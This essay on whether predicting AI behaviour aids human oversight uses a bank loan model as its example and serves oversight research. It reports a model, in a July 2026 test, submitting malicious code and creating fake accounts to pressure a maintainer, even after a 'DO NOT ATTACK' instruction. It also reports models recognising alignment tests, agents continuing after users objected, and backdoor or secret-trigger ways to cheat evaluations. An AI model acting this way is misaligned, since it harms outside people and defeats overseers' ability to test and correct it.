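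Irregular errors were the hardest to learn. In one version, the adviser was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of players making the best choice stayed near half. Accepting advice about an object outside the rule then earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), instead of 4. Even a player who understood the rule perfectly would have lost money often enough to doubt it. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a slightly less accurate model can be better if people can learn where it fails.

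This is good evidence that people can learn a system's error boundary, but weaker evidence that prediction improves oversight. Players could not judge the objects on their own, so knowing when the adviser would err was the only skill that could earn money. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, which probably makes learning look easier than it is. Players learned after every round whether they had chosen well, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay.

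Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a more realistic task that mixes predicting errors with noticing them. Their 45 participants, whose knowledge of French varied, could listen to French sentences and read machine translations of them. They chose which sentences a professional should translate again, and another model used the resulting passage to answer a question. Participants earned up to 12 points for a correct answer, with a deduction for each sentence they sent to the professional, and lost 6 points if they missed an error that led to a wrong answer.

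Over 16 passages, people with intermediate or fluent French got better at choosing the sentences that mattered. People with little French tended to send away more sentences instead. They often couldn't judge the translations, so practice with the system didn't make up for knowing little French.

Some participants also saw likely errors highlighted. In this group, 70% of answers were correct, compared with 65% in the group without any aid, but the average total score was lower (39 points against 47) because people often sent away whatever the tool highlighted. These figures are rough, with 15 people in each group, but they show why counting caught errors isn't enough. A supervisor who overrules the loan model on every file will never let one of its errors through, but will also make the model useless to the bank.

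### Evidence from language models and agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured both how well people predict a language model or agent and how well the same people catch its errors, although a wider search might find one. The closest is probably an experiment in *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), which tested understanding with a quiz instead of predictions.

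Forty-eight people wrote a cover letter with an assistant based on GPT-3.5. The researchers had added a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions. Half the participants first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked. The second group did better on a quiz about how the assistant worked, but their letters contained more errors per word, and they accepted more of the flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters.

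Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. Another explanation is that 67% of the group with the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. The researchers found no significant effect of native language, but with 48 people they could easily have missed one. In their pilot study of eight people, by contrast, those who knew how the assistant worked accepted a smaller share of flawed suggestions. The knowledge also wasn't very relevant to the task, since knowing that the assistant filters its suggestions before displaying them doesn't help someone spot a misspelt word.

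People can work hard at overseeing AI agents and feel confident without catching the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for an agent that operates a computer. The display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

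Researchers could test the link directly by scoring the same people on all three skills, measuring how well they catch errors during ordinary work, when nobody has told them to study the model. A correlation wouldn't be enough, because knowing a lot about lending could raise all three scores. To isolate the effect of knowing the model, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to practise predicting it, give the others the same amount of practice at judging loans, and see which group catches more errors.

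Detecting even a correlation would take more people than most of these studies had. Researchers need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. If half the variation in each score is noise, which is plausible for short tests, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as 0.15, and they will need about 350 people.

### Can an overseer manage without prediction?

One reasonable view is that supervisors need to predict a model's behaviour to decide where to look and what to forbid, but that prediction isn't enough for oversight. As the experiments with apartments and food show, people who can predict a model may still fail to look carefully at the case in front of them.

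The main objection is that people can often check finished work without having predicted it, as the colleague did when he noticed the eleven new accounts. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers who use software agents review code after the agent writes it, but also set limits beforehand, plan with the agent and watch it work. Some found the finished code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

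That shortcut fails if the tests don't cover the defect, which is much like what happened in *Looks Fine to Me*. To choose a test that would reveal a hidden defect, a person needs some idea of what the agent is likely to get wrong. So even checking can depend on predicting the agent's errors, though not its exact output. The developer can choose a useful test for a date function without knowing how the agent will write it, as long as she suspects that the code will mishandle leap years.

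The objection therefore succeeds against output prediction, since an overseer who can check every result and undo any mistake does not need to predict outputs. When she can check only some results, or when the model's actions are irreversible, she needs to know where errors are likely. So a bank that wants to use prediction tests for oversight should ask its supervisors "Will the model get this case wrong?" at least as often as "What will the model decide?"

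Different people can do different parts of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe layers in which some people correct single outputs as they appear and others study a system's behaviour over weeks to retrain or redesign it. An analyst who knows the loan model's error patterns could choose which files to review, and an experienced loan officer who knows nothing about the model could review them.

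### Time, attention and a way to stop the model

Overseeing an agent also takes a lot of attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the person using an agent has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's actions, judge whether they are accurate and safe, and foresee their consequences, all at once. To do this, she must keep a mental model of a large and varied stream of information. When the decisions become routine, people tend to respond quickly and intuitively, and they are then most likely to miss a familiar-looking mistake.

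She also needs time and authority. Gaube and colleagues list time, resources and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. Manheim and Homewood describe an extreme case in which a person's job is to approve decisions a system has already made. If the bank judges its supervisor by how many files she clears each hour, she may approve a decision she correctly expected to be wrong.

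A supervisor also needs a chance to act, and her action has to work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses incidents in which people's interactions with agents went wrong. In 54 of the 60 incidents in one group, users could intervene only late or not at all, because the agent had already begun or finished something consequential. In another group of 42, people tried to intervene, but 25 times the agent carried on or made things worse after the user objected, and 17 times it continued despite an attempt to regain control. These are counts of known failures, so they don't show how often agents ignore people in general. In these cases, even a perfect prediction of the agent's next step would have helped only if the user had made it before the agent started.

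A rough calculation shows how these conditions combine. Suppose the loan model makes 100 wrong decisions in a month, and the supervisor opens 60 of those files because she expects errors there. She recognises half of the mistakes in the files she opens, and two-thirds of those reach her in time to be stopped, so she prevents 20. If training in prediction led her to open 90 of the files, she would prevent 30. But if the same training made the model's decisions seem so familiar that she recognised only a third of the mistakes in those files, she would again prevent only 20.

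## What happens to the test as models become more capable?

The bank will replace its loan model from time to time, perhaps every year. Suppose its supervisors correctly predict 66% of one model's decisions and 86% of its successor's. The score could rise by that much even if they had learned nothing about either model, so the increase alone wouldn't show that they understand the new one better.

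### A score that moves by itself

Imagine a supervisor who knows nothing about the model. On a yes-or-no question, she predicts that the model will give the right answer if she knows it, and otherwise she guesses. Let *k* be the share of questions she can answer and *a* the model's accuracy. On the questions she can answer, her prediction matches the model's output whenever the model is right, which adds *k* × *a* to her score. On the rest she matches it half the time, whatever the model does:

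match = *k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2

Suppose a person predicts that a model will answer correctly whenever she knows the answer herself, and that her guesses on the other questions match the model's answers half the time. If she knows 80% of the answers and the model is 70% accurate, she matches it on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 66% of questions. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, she matches it on 86%.

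Researchers tend to write harder questions when models start getting nearly everything right. Suppose she knows the answers to only 30% of the new questions, and the model still gets 95% right. Her score falls to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.35, or 63.5%. Her understanding of the model seems to have risen by 20 points and then fallen sharply, but she had no understanding of it at any stage.

The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate on the questions she can answer and the ones she can't. If the 95%-accurate model made all its errors on questions she can't answer, her score on the original questions would be 90%, so the misleading rise would be larger.

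Now suppose she does know something about the model. Let *d* be the share of the model's errors that she foresees, among the questions she can answer, and assume that she never expects an error that doesn't happen:

match = *k* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *d*] + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2

| Share of errors she foresees | Old model, 70% accurate | New model, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| A quarter | 72% | 87% |
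| Half | 78% | 88% |

Foreseeing half of the errors adds 12 points to her score with the old model but only 2 points with the new one. If she foresaw half of the old model's errors but only a quarter of the new one's, her score would still rise from 78% to 87%. The raw score therefore depends less on her knowledge of the model's errors, which is the knowledge the bank most needs her to have.

Tests of whether explanations are faithful can have a similar problem. Mayne and colleagues point out that many of them look for faulty reasoning or for models that fall for planted cues, failures that disappear as models improve. They designed NSG partly to avoid this. NSG corrects for a rising baseline, but it doesn't distinguish predictions about the model's errors from predictions about its correct answers.

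### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a person with superhuman intelligence, and his editor told him that no one could write it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, named a related idea after him. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. They could still predict that it would try to win and would probably succeed.

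*Vingean uncertainty* means being less sure of a more capable system's exact actions but more sure of their result. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that this limit on prediction applies to people working without a machine's help. It also concludes that anyone who approves the design of a new AI system must do so without knowing exactly what the system will do.

Yudkowsky contrasts the chess computer Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. An onlooker gives a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but she should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move she thought unlikely probably has a strength she missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

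A surprise also becomes weaker evidence of a model error as the model becomes more accurate. The supervisor who knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest is right 90% of the time. She disagrees with the 70% accurate model on 34% of questions, and the model is wrong in 79% of those disagreements (0.9 × 0.3 ÷ 0.34). She disagrees with the 95% accurate model on only 14% of questions, and the model is wrong in 32% of those disagreements. Reviewing the decisions that surprise her is still worthwhile, since 32% is well above the model's overall error rate of 5%. But she is now the one who is wrong in most disagreements, and she may learn to ignore them.

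The chess argument rules out only the prediction of every move. Some moves are forced or obvious, so a modest player could predict many of Deep Blue's moves and still lose every game. The argument also fails in very simple, closed settings. Anyone who knows how to play noughts and crosses perfectly can follow a perfect machine, because the machine can't do anything cleverer. A loan decision with two outcomes may also be easy to predict, even if the supervisor can't understand the model's reasons.

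For more complicated work, a test should have people predict the results, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests for generative models. If an agent is going to rewrite a bank's payment software, a supervisor could usefully predict whether the new software will handle refunds correctly, but asking her to predict its code would be pointless.

An overseer should also predict whether an agent will stay within its limits. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal, and it could only make legal chess moves. An agent with internet access can complete its task in ways that nobody would have allowed, so an accurate prediction that it will probably succeed can still miss the most important thing about how it behaves.

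### Are newer models harder to anticipate?

The best evidence would come from the same people taking the same test on a long series of models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) comes fairly close, although it tested predictions about parts of a model. These parts were individual *units*, the small components of a network that each respond to certain patterns. People saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that hardly did, then chose which of two new images would activate it more.

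The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, to one with 13 times as many parameters. Some had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million. People were right about 80% of the time for all nine models when the examples were real photographs, and they were slightly less accurate on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. There had been reasons to expect the larger models to be easier to predict. Models trained on more data tend to make more human-like decisions, and a larger model has more units, so each might have to represent fewer things.

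The choice of test images mattered far more than the choice of model. The first test used the images that activated each unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images with two of the models, people's accuracy fell sharply. With computer-generated examples instead of photographs, it fell almost to chance. Anyone tracking prediction scores over several years could therefore accidentally create a trend by choosing slightly different cases.

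These models are now old and small, and someone who can't predict a single unit may still predict the whole model's output. The evidence on explanations from newer language models is mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became more helpful with model size only among the smallest models.

Other research has looked at whether people can tell where a model will fail. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing text. They rated each question from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people they expected to fail it. The models were more accurate on questions that people find easy, so human difficulty was a useful guide to where they would fail. But the models were hardly ever fully reliable, even on the easiest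 questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

Addition shows why failures become harder to anticipate as models become more capable. Early models couldn't add 20 and 183, so nobody used them as calculators, and their failures were easy to predict. Later models could add numbers with 50 digits or more, but might still fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the same sum was written with a plus sign. Newer models were also much more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where older ones avoided the question. People checking the answers often missed errors on difficult questions, which fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that people extend trust too readily from one answer to another.

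The newest models in that study date from 2023, and some of the apparent errors on easy questions may have been due to flawed questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked models' mistakes on popular tests by hand. In most of these tests, wrong labels or badly written questions explained most of the mistakes. After the researchers corrected the tests, almost every model still made errors on almost every one.

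More recent comparisons suggest that people and models still find partly different things hard. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used word-finding puzzles. More than 80% of people found "loll" and "illicit", while models missed each of them about 98% of the time. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgements were wrong. The researchers examined these puzzles and found no single reason for its success.

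Models don't necessarily become less like people in every respect as they grow. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that larger models came closer to people's ranking of which kinds of sentence are hard.

What people find difficult remains a rough guide to where a model will fail, but it can be badly wrong in particular cases. Experience with other models may be a better guide in those cases. In the word-finding study, puzzle difficulty was more similar across models than between any model and people, although the researchers measured the two kinds of similarity differently. A supervisor who has learned that one language model overlooks words with double letters might reasonably suspect that the next one does too.

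### Behaviour too rare for a panel to see

A more capable model may do serious harm only very rarely. If it does something unacceptable on one file in 10,000, a test with 200 files has about a 2% chance of including such a case, so a person who predicts that the model will never do this will almost always get a perfect score.

For such cases, Jones and colleagues start from the probability that each query triggers the unwanted behaviour, which they can estimate by running the query many times and counting. Most queries have a tiny probability, but a few have a much larger one. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* exceeds. They found that it tends to follow a simple pattern, where *C* and *s* are constants:

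−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*s*)

They estimate the constants from the ten riskiest queries in a small test, then extend the pattern to larger numbers. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of triggering the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The left-hand side falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, when *n* grows tenfold. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the developer can predict, without having seen such a query, that one in 100,000 should have about a 2% chance.

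In one set of forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 queries to estimate the risk from the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers.

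Many small risks can also add up without any single query standing out. If 10,000 queries each have a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

The researchers didn't test the method on anything close to the billions of queries that a popular model may handle. The forecasts depend on only ten of the sampled queries, so they are sensitive to which queries are sampled. Someone also has to decide which behaviour to look for, so the method can't replace people's ideas about what might go wrong. It also assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use. That assumption may fail if people adapt their queries to the model, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

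### What the model says it would do

Supervisors who try to predict a model's behaviour by asking it can be badly wrong, as an investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, shows. In July 2026, the institute was testing Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on cybersecurity tasks with access to the real internet. The model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

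In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation with a simulated internet. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. In some runs they let the model continue the task. In others they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone or go beyond what the task allowed.

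After about four additions, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section reading "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is close to a counterfactual simulation test, and a supervisor could easily fail it. She would reasonably expect the new information to stop the attack, and asking the model would have made her more confident. Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

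The institute also built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 1% or less for the Anthropic models released after Mythos 5. It's unclear how much of that improvement would carry over to real use, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise that the scenarios were testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

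Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it has recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, so the second figure doesn't prove the model had recognised the test while working.

Two models can also behave well in a test for different reasons. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios. The reasons for holding back in GPT-5.5's reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, while those in Opus 5.5's were mostly harm or the limits of the task. A supervisor who knew only that both scored 0% would predict the same behaviour from both in a setting where an attack was easier, and might be wrong about GPT-5.5.

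All of this evidence comes from simulated cybersecurity tasks, and much of it relies on what the models wrote about themselves. But it gives the bank a good reason to have supervisors predict what the model does, and to score their predictions against its behaviour rather than what it says about its behaviour when asked.

### A test the bank could repeat for years

Suppose the bank wants to know in 2030 whether its supervisors can anticipate its loan model as well as they could in 2026. Each time it changes models, it could do the following:

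1. Keep the same panel of loan officers as far as possible, and add a few newcomers.
2. Give everyone the same number of practice cases with feedback, the same time for each test case and the same aids.
3. Sort the cases into bands by how hard people find them, and choose cases so that the model is wrong on half of those in each band.
4. Ask each person for her own decision on the case and for the probability that the model will reject the applicant.
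5. Have the same people predict the new model and the previous one in the same week.

Balancing the cases solves most of the problem with the raw score. If the model is wrong on half of them, *a* is 0.5 and the earlier formula becomes:

match = ½ + (*k* × *d*) ÷ 2

The model's ordinary accuracy no longer affects the score. The supervisor who foresaw half of the old model's errors and a quarter of the new one's would now score 70% on the old model and 60% on the new one, whereas her raw score rose from 78% to 87%.

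Her score still depends on *k*, the share of cases she can judge for herself. If harder cases reduced *k* from 80% to 30%, the score of a supervisor who foresees half of the errors would drop from 70% to 57.5%, even though she knew no less about the model. The difficulty bands are meant to prevent this by letting the bank compare cases of similar difficulty.

The bank's difficulty bands should be based on how people outside the panel decide the cases under the same time limit, not on the model's own ratings. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, models could identify the hardest tasks, but their other difficulty ratings barely matched how often they succeeded. Another option is to rate what each case demands on fixed scales, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes. Those ratings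 don't change as models improve, and they helped predict whether a model would succeed on new kinds of task.

Finding enough errors will become harder as models improve. If the model is wrong on one easy file in a thousand, the bank must check about 50,000 easy files to find 50 errors, and some of those will be mistakes in the bank's own records. The problem is worse in the hardest band, where the bank can't balance right and wrong decisions if nobody there can tell which are which. This is likely to happen more often with more capable models.

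Asking the supervisor for her own decision helps show how much of her score comes from sharing the model's mistakes. The bank can take how often her predictions match the model's decisions, subtract how often her own decisions match them, and treat the difference as a rough measure of what she knows about the model. Deciding first may pull her predictions towards her own view, so half of the panel should give their own decisions in a later session.

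Keeping the same panel stops changes in membership from looking like a trend. But its members will get better at the test with practice, and they may become more used to AI in general. They should therefore also predict the previous model in the same week, since any general improvement should help with both models. This requires continued access to the old model, or enough saved decisions from it. The panel will also have worked with the old model for longer, so the newcomers, who have used neither, provide a useful check. The bank could also look at people's wrong predictions about the new model. If many of them match what the old model would have decided, the supervisors are relying on outdated knowledge and need to learn what has changed.

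If predictors get the same time and aids every year, better tools can't hide that a model has become harder to predict. But the bank's supervisors won't be using 2026 tools in 2030, so a second group could use the best tools available each year to show whether they offset the added difficulty. When an agent works for days, predictors may be able to read only a small part of its instructions in a few minutes. The bank should still keep the time limit if its supervisors have only a few minutes themselves, because the growing amount to read is part of what makes the agent hard to oversee.

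Probability forecasts can show that people are becoming less sure before they start making more mistakes. The bank should score them with a Brier or logarithmic score instead of only checking whether the stated probabilities are right on average. As Yudkowsky notes, someone who gives each of 20 legal chess moves a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though those forecasts give no information about the player.

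Probabilities from a balanced test also need converting before supervisors use them in ordinary work. Suppose a supervisor's forecast implies an 80% chance that the model is wrong, or odds of 4 to 1. Errors and correct decisions are equally common in the test, but in ordinary work the 95% accurate model makes one error for every 19 correct decisions. The same evidence there gives odds of 4 to 19, or a 17% chance of an error.

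The panel would have to be large. Suppose each person answers 30 cases, half of them model errors, and 5% of the variation in answers comes from differences between people. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% in how well people predict the model's errors would take about 160 people per model. Detecting the same fall separately for errors and correct decisions in each of three bands would take about 330. Using the same people for both models should reduce these numbers, but few banks could run the test alone. Several banks that use the same model might share the cost.

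This design can't measure rare behaviour, for which the bank would need statistical estimates like those of Jones and colleagues. But it can reduce the problem of models recognising tests if the bank takes cases from the model's ordinary work, hides the decisions the model made, and asks the panel to predict them. The model wasn't being tested when it made those decisions. However, this only covers situations that have already come up, and the bank will sometimes need to know what the model would do in a situation that is too risky to try.

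## Should developers have to show that they can predict their models?

A bank that buys its loan model from another company can learn less about it than the developer can, because the developer can run the model millions of times, look inside it and compare it with earlier versions. A regulator might therefore expect the developer to predict how the model will behave before anyone uses it. Researchers have proposed several ways to test whether developers can do this, but no law appears to require any of them.

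### Three proposals

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made the broadest proposal in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). He thought behavioural tests could show what a model can do but not whether it is safe, because a capable model might recognise a safety test and behave well to pass it. He therefore wanted evaluators to also check whether the developer understands what kind of model it has produced and why. The standard would become stricter as models became more capable, and developers could meet it by any method that worked.

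Hubinger acknowledged that nobody knew how to measure this understanding. One of his ideas was to see whether a developer could fix a fault by removing training data alone, since that requires knowing what the model learned from each piece. Another was to make developers explain every failure after it happened. He thought this might be enough if AI advanced slowly, although an explanation would come too late for a failure that nobody could undo. He also considered prediction, but doubted that it would prove understanding.

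Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a very strict prediction test in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023). A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a probability. In Turner's test, the government would choose a few hundred prompts, and the developer would have to state the model's probabilities for the next token without running the model. For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", the developer might say that the most likely token is "unlocked", at 4%, followed by "achieved", at 1.5%. Developers could use other AI models only if they could predict those models equally well.

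The predictions wouldn't have to be perfect. Turner suggested limiting their average error, measured in logarithms of probability. If the developer predicts 2% for "unlocked" and the model gives it 4%, the error on that token is ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02), or 0.69.

Turner expected the test to stop companies from training new frontier models for a long time, and he thought that would be good. He thought even a tiny model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters would probably fail without serious research. The limit could start loose and tighten over time, but he thought the test would be far too easy if developers only had to predict, for example, which algorithm a model would write in a coding task.

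The third proposal is much less strict. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the research organisation GovAI, suggests *prediction evaluations*, in which a developer or other body must predict a model's results on evaluations it has not yet run. Chan's main example imagines a regulator that must approve high-risk models before release:

1. The developer submits its model and the results of its own evaluations.
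2. The regulator builds new test evaluations of the same kind, with more varied inputs.
3. It puts the developer's staff in a monitored environment where they can't run these tests, and gives them a detailed description of each one.
4. For each test, the staff answer yes or no to the question "Will the model succeed?"
5. The regulator compares their answers with the model's results.

If the developer's evaluations covered some chemical weapons, for example, the new tests could cover different ones. They could also give the model extra tools, such as web search, because users may do the same after release.

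Chan treats a score near 50% as evidence that the developer doesn't know how its results carry over to new situations. Depending on how much harm the model could do, the regulator might ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring, or block release until the developer scores higher.

A score of 50% is a sensible benchmark only if the model succeeds on about half the tests. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. If the developer gets 36 out of 40 right and the control group gets 34, the developer has shown very little, because the margin of error on 40 questions is about 9 percentage points either way.

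### Would a pass show that the developer understands the model?

Hubinger objected to Turner's proposal in a comment, quoting his earlier doubts about prediction. His main argument was that success in predicting cases a regulator can test might not carry over to the dangerous cases, some of which nobody can test.

He calls this the RSA-2048 problem, after a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes is extremely hard, but anyone who has them can check them by multiplying. A model that misbehaved only when given the correct primes would pass every test, because the testers couldn't supply them. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Hubinger argues more generally that a model could behave as if it were being tested until it receives an input that would be very hard to fake.

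Turner didn't think training was likely to produce a model that behaved like this, though he agreed that one could exist. Hubinger replied that a guess about what was likely wasn't a good enough reason to certify a model as safe.

Turner's stronger argument was that developers would have to learn how the model works internally to predict it precisely. He accepted that knowing the patterns of ordinary web text would help them at first, but thought they would need to understand the model itself to reduce their error below a certain level.

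Hubinger answered with a thought experiment in which a superintelligent model has its own goal and predicts web text almost perfectly because doing so serves that goal for now. The developers can predict its output by building the best predictor of web text they can, without learning anything about the goal. They would pass the test, but their predictions would fail when the model found a good opportunity to act against the developers.

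Turner replied that regulators wouldn't start with a superintelligent model, because developers would have to predict each generation of models before training a larger one. He also argued that a model's exact probabilities probably reveal something about its internal structure, even if the model is only pretending. He was unsure how much they reveal, and conceded that 200 sets of probabilities might fit many different models. He suggested a harder test that developers couldn't pass just by knowing the patterns of web text. They would have to predict what the model does after someone alters its internal activity.

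They also disagreed about whether developers could pass by training a similar model and watching what it does. Hubinger said this would produce no extra understanding. Turner replied that his rule about helper models would forbid it. However, he saw a gap in the rule, because developers might understand several helpers separately without understanding what they do in combination. He thought developers should have to predict the combined system too.

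Hubinger seems right that passing a prediction test wouldn't prove that developers understand their models. In the experiment with ranked posts, one participant was right 87% of the time using a theory that had nothing to do with the algorithm. Turner's idea that extremely precise prediction would require knowledge of a model's internals is still plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it on a large model.

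An average error also hides rare surprises, which Hubinger raised as a problem for any measure of understanding. Suppose a developer's probabilities are off by about 10% on each of 299 prompts and by a factor of 20 on the last one. The last prompt adds only 0.01 to an average error of about 0.1, though it could be the one that matters. Turner suggested giving more weight to important prompts, such as attempts to turn the model into an agent, but that requires knowing which prompts are important.

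Turner originally presented the test as sufficient for releasing a powerful model. He withdrew that claim on June 26, 2023, after the exchange with Hubinger, and described the test as one tool among several. On March 26, 2024, he stopped endorsing the proposal, writing "I realized I don't believe in deceptive alignment". *Deceptive alignment* means that a model behaves well in training and testing because this helps it pursue a different goal later. Turner has also said, more narrowly, that he doubts deceptive alignment arises in pretrained models, and concluded that pretraining a large language model isn't inherently dangerous.

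The second withdrawal concerns the danger of deceptive alignment, not how well the test works. But people who still worry about that danger can't rely on the test either, because a deceptive model is the kind most likely to pass it. Prediction tests are probably better suited to ordinary failures, such as a loan model that works well on salaried applicants and badly on self-employed ones. Chan's proposal fits that purpose well because it deals with how results carry over to new conditions.

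### Ways to cheat

Readers of Turner's proposal suggested several ways for a developer to pass without understanding its model. The most serious was to train the model to be simple and predictable unless the prompt begins with a secret string of characters. The regulator wouldn't know the string, so it would test only the simple behaviour. The reader who suggested this compared it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly during official tests than on the road. Turner said this one concerned him. Checking that the developer releases the same model it submitted wouldn't help, because the submitted model would already be trained to respond to the string.

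Another suggestion was to push the model towards very simple statistics, such as which word usually follows which, and then use those statistics to make just enough correct predictions. Turner wasn't concerned about this method because he thought it would badly hurt the model's performance. A commenter also pointed out that a developer close to passing could make its model more predictable only on the kinds of prompt the regulator was likely to use.

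Turner counted it as a benefit that his test would encourage developers to make their models more predictable. But a developer could cheat by making a model predictable only in the test. A regulator can make this harder by choosing unfamiliar prompts and never reusing them, as Turner proposed.

A model can also be predictable and harmful. When a commenter raised this, Turner agreed that his test covered only whether a model is predictable, and that other tests would have to show whether it is safe.

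### Should some mistakes cost more than others?

Chan notes that underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator might want to punish underestimates more heavily. But developers would then have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do.

Suppose a regulator asks a developer whether its model will succeed at a dangerous task, and deducts 4 points for a wrong "no" and 1 point for a wrong "yes". If the developer thinks the model has probability *p* of succeeding, it expects to lose 4*p* points by saying "no" and 1 − *p* points by saying "yes", so "yes" is the better answer whenever *p* is above 20%. A developer who is 25% sure the model will succeed and one who is certain would both say "yes", so the regulator couldn't tell them apart.

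Chan suggests that the regulator could judge the reasoning behind each prediction as well as the prediction itself, or penalise developers who consistently overestimate. The regulator could instead ask for probabilities and use a Brier score, which rewards developers for stating what they believe. It could then decide how cautiously to respond to, say, a 25% risk. A developer might still understate a risk to win approval, so the regulator would need to check the developer's record over many predictions.

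### Would it be simpler to run more evaluations?

Chan also raises what may be the best practical objection, that a developer unsure how its results will carry over could run a wider range of evaluations instead of making predictions. If those also suggest the model is safe, the developer may be justified in releasing it even if some of the results were surprising. Chan adds that prediction scores might hardly differ between developers or models, in which case testing each developer would be of little use.

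This objection is strong when evaluations are cheap and safe to run, but weaker when a trial could cause harm or when users will do things no evaluator has thought of. In those cases, the developer has to extrapolate from the results it has, and a prediction evaluation tests whether it can.

Like other evaluations of a model, a prediction evaluation depends on how the model behaves in tests. If the model recognises a test and behaves well, a developer who predicted good behaviour gets full marks, even though the result doesn't show what the model will do after release. The fairest check is to compare predictions with what the model does in ordinary use.

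### What developers publish

OpenAI has started to make that comparison. It has a new model write the next reply in old conversations, then counts how often the replies contain various kinds of bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes its forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour by GPT-5.4 as "pre-registered". Across that model and earlier ones, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

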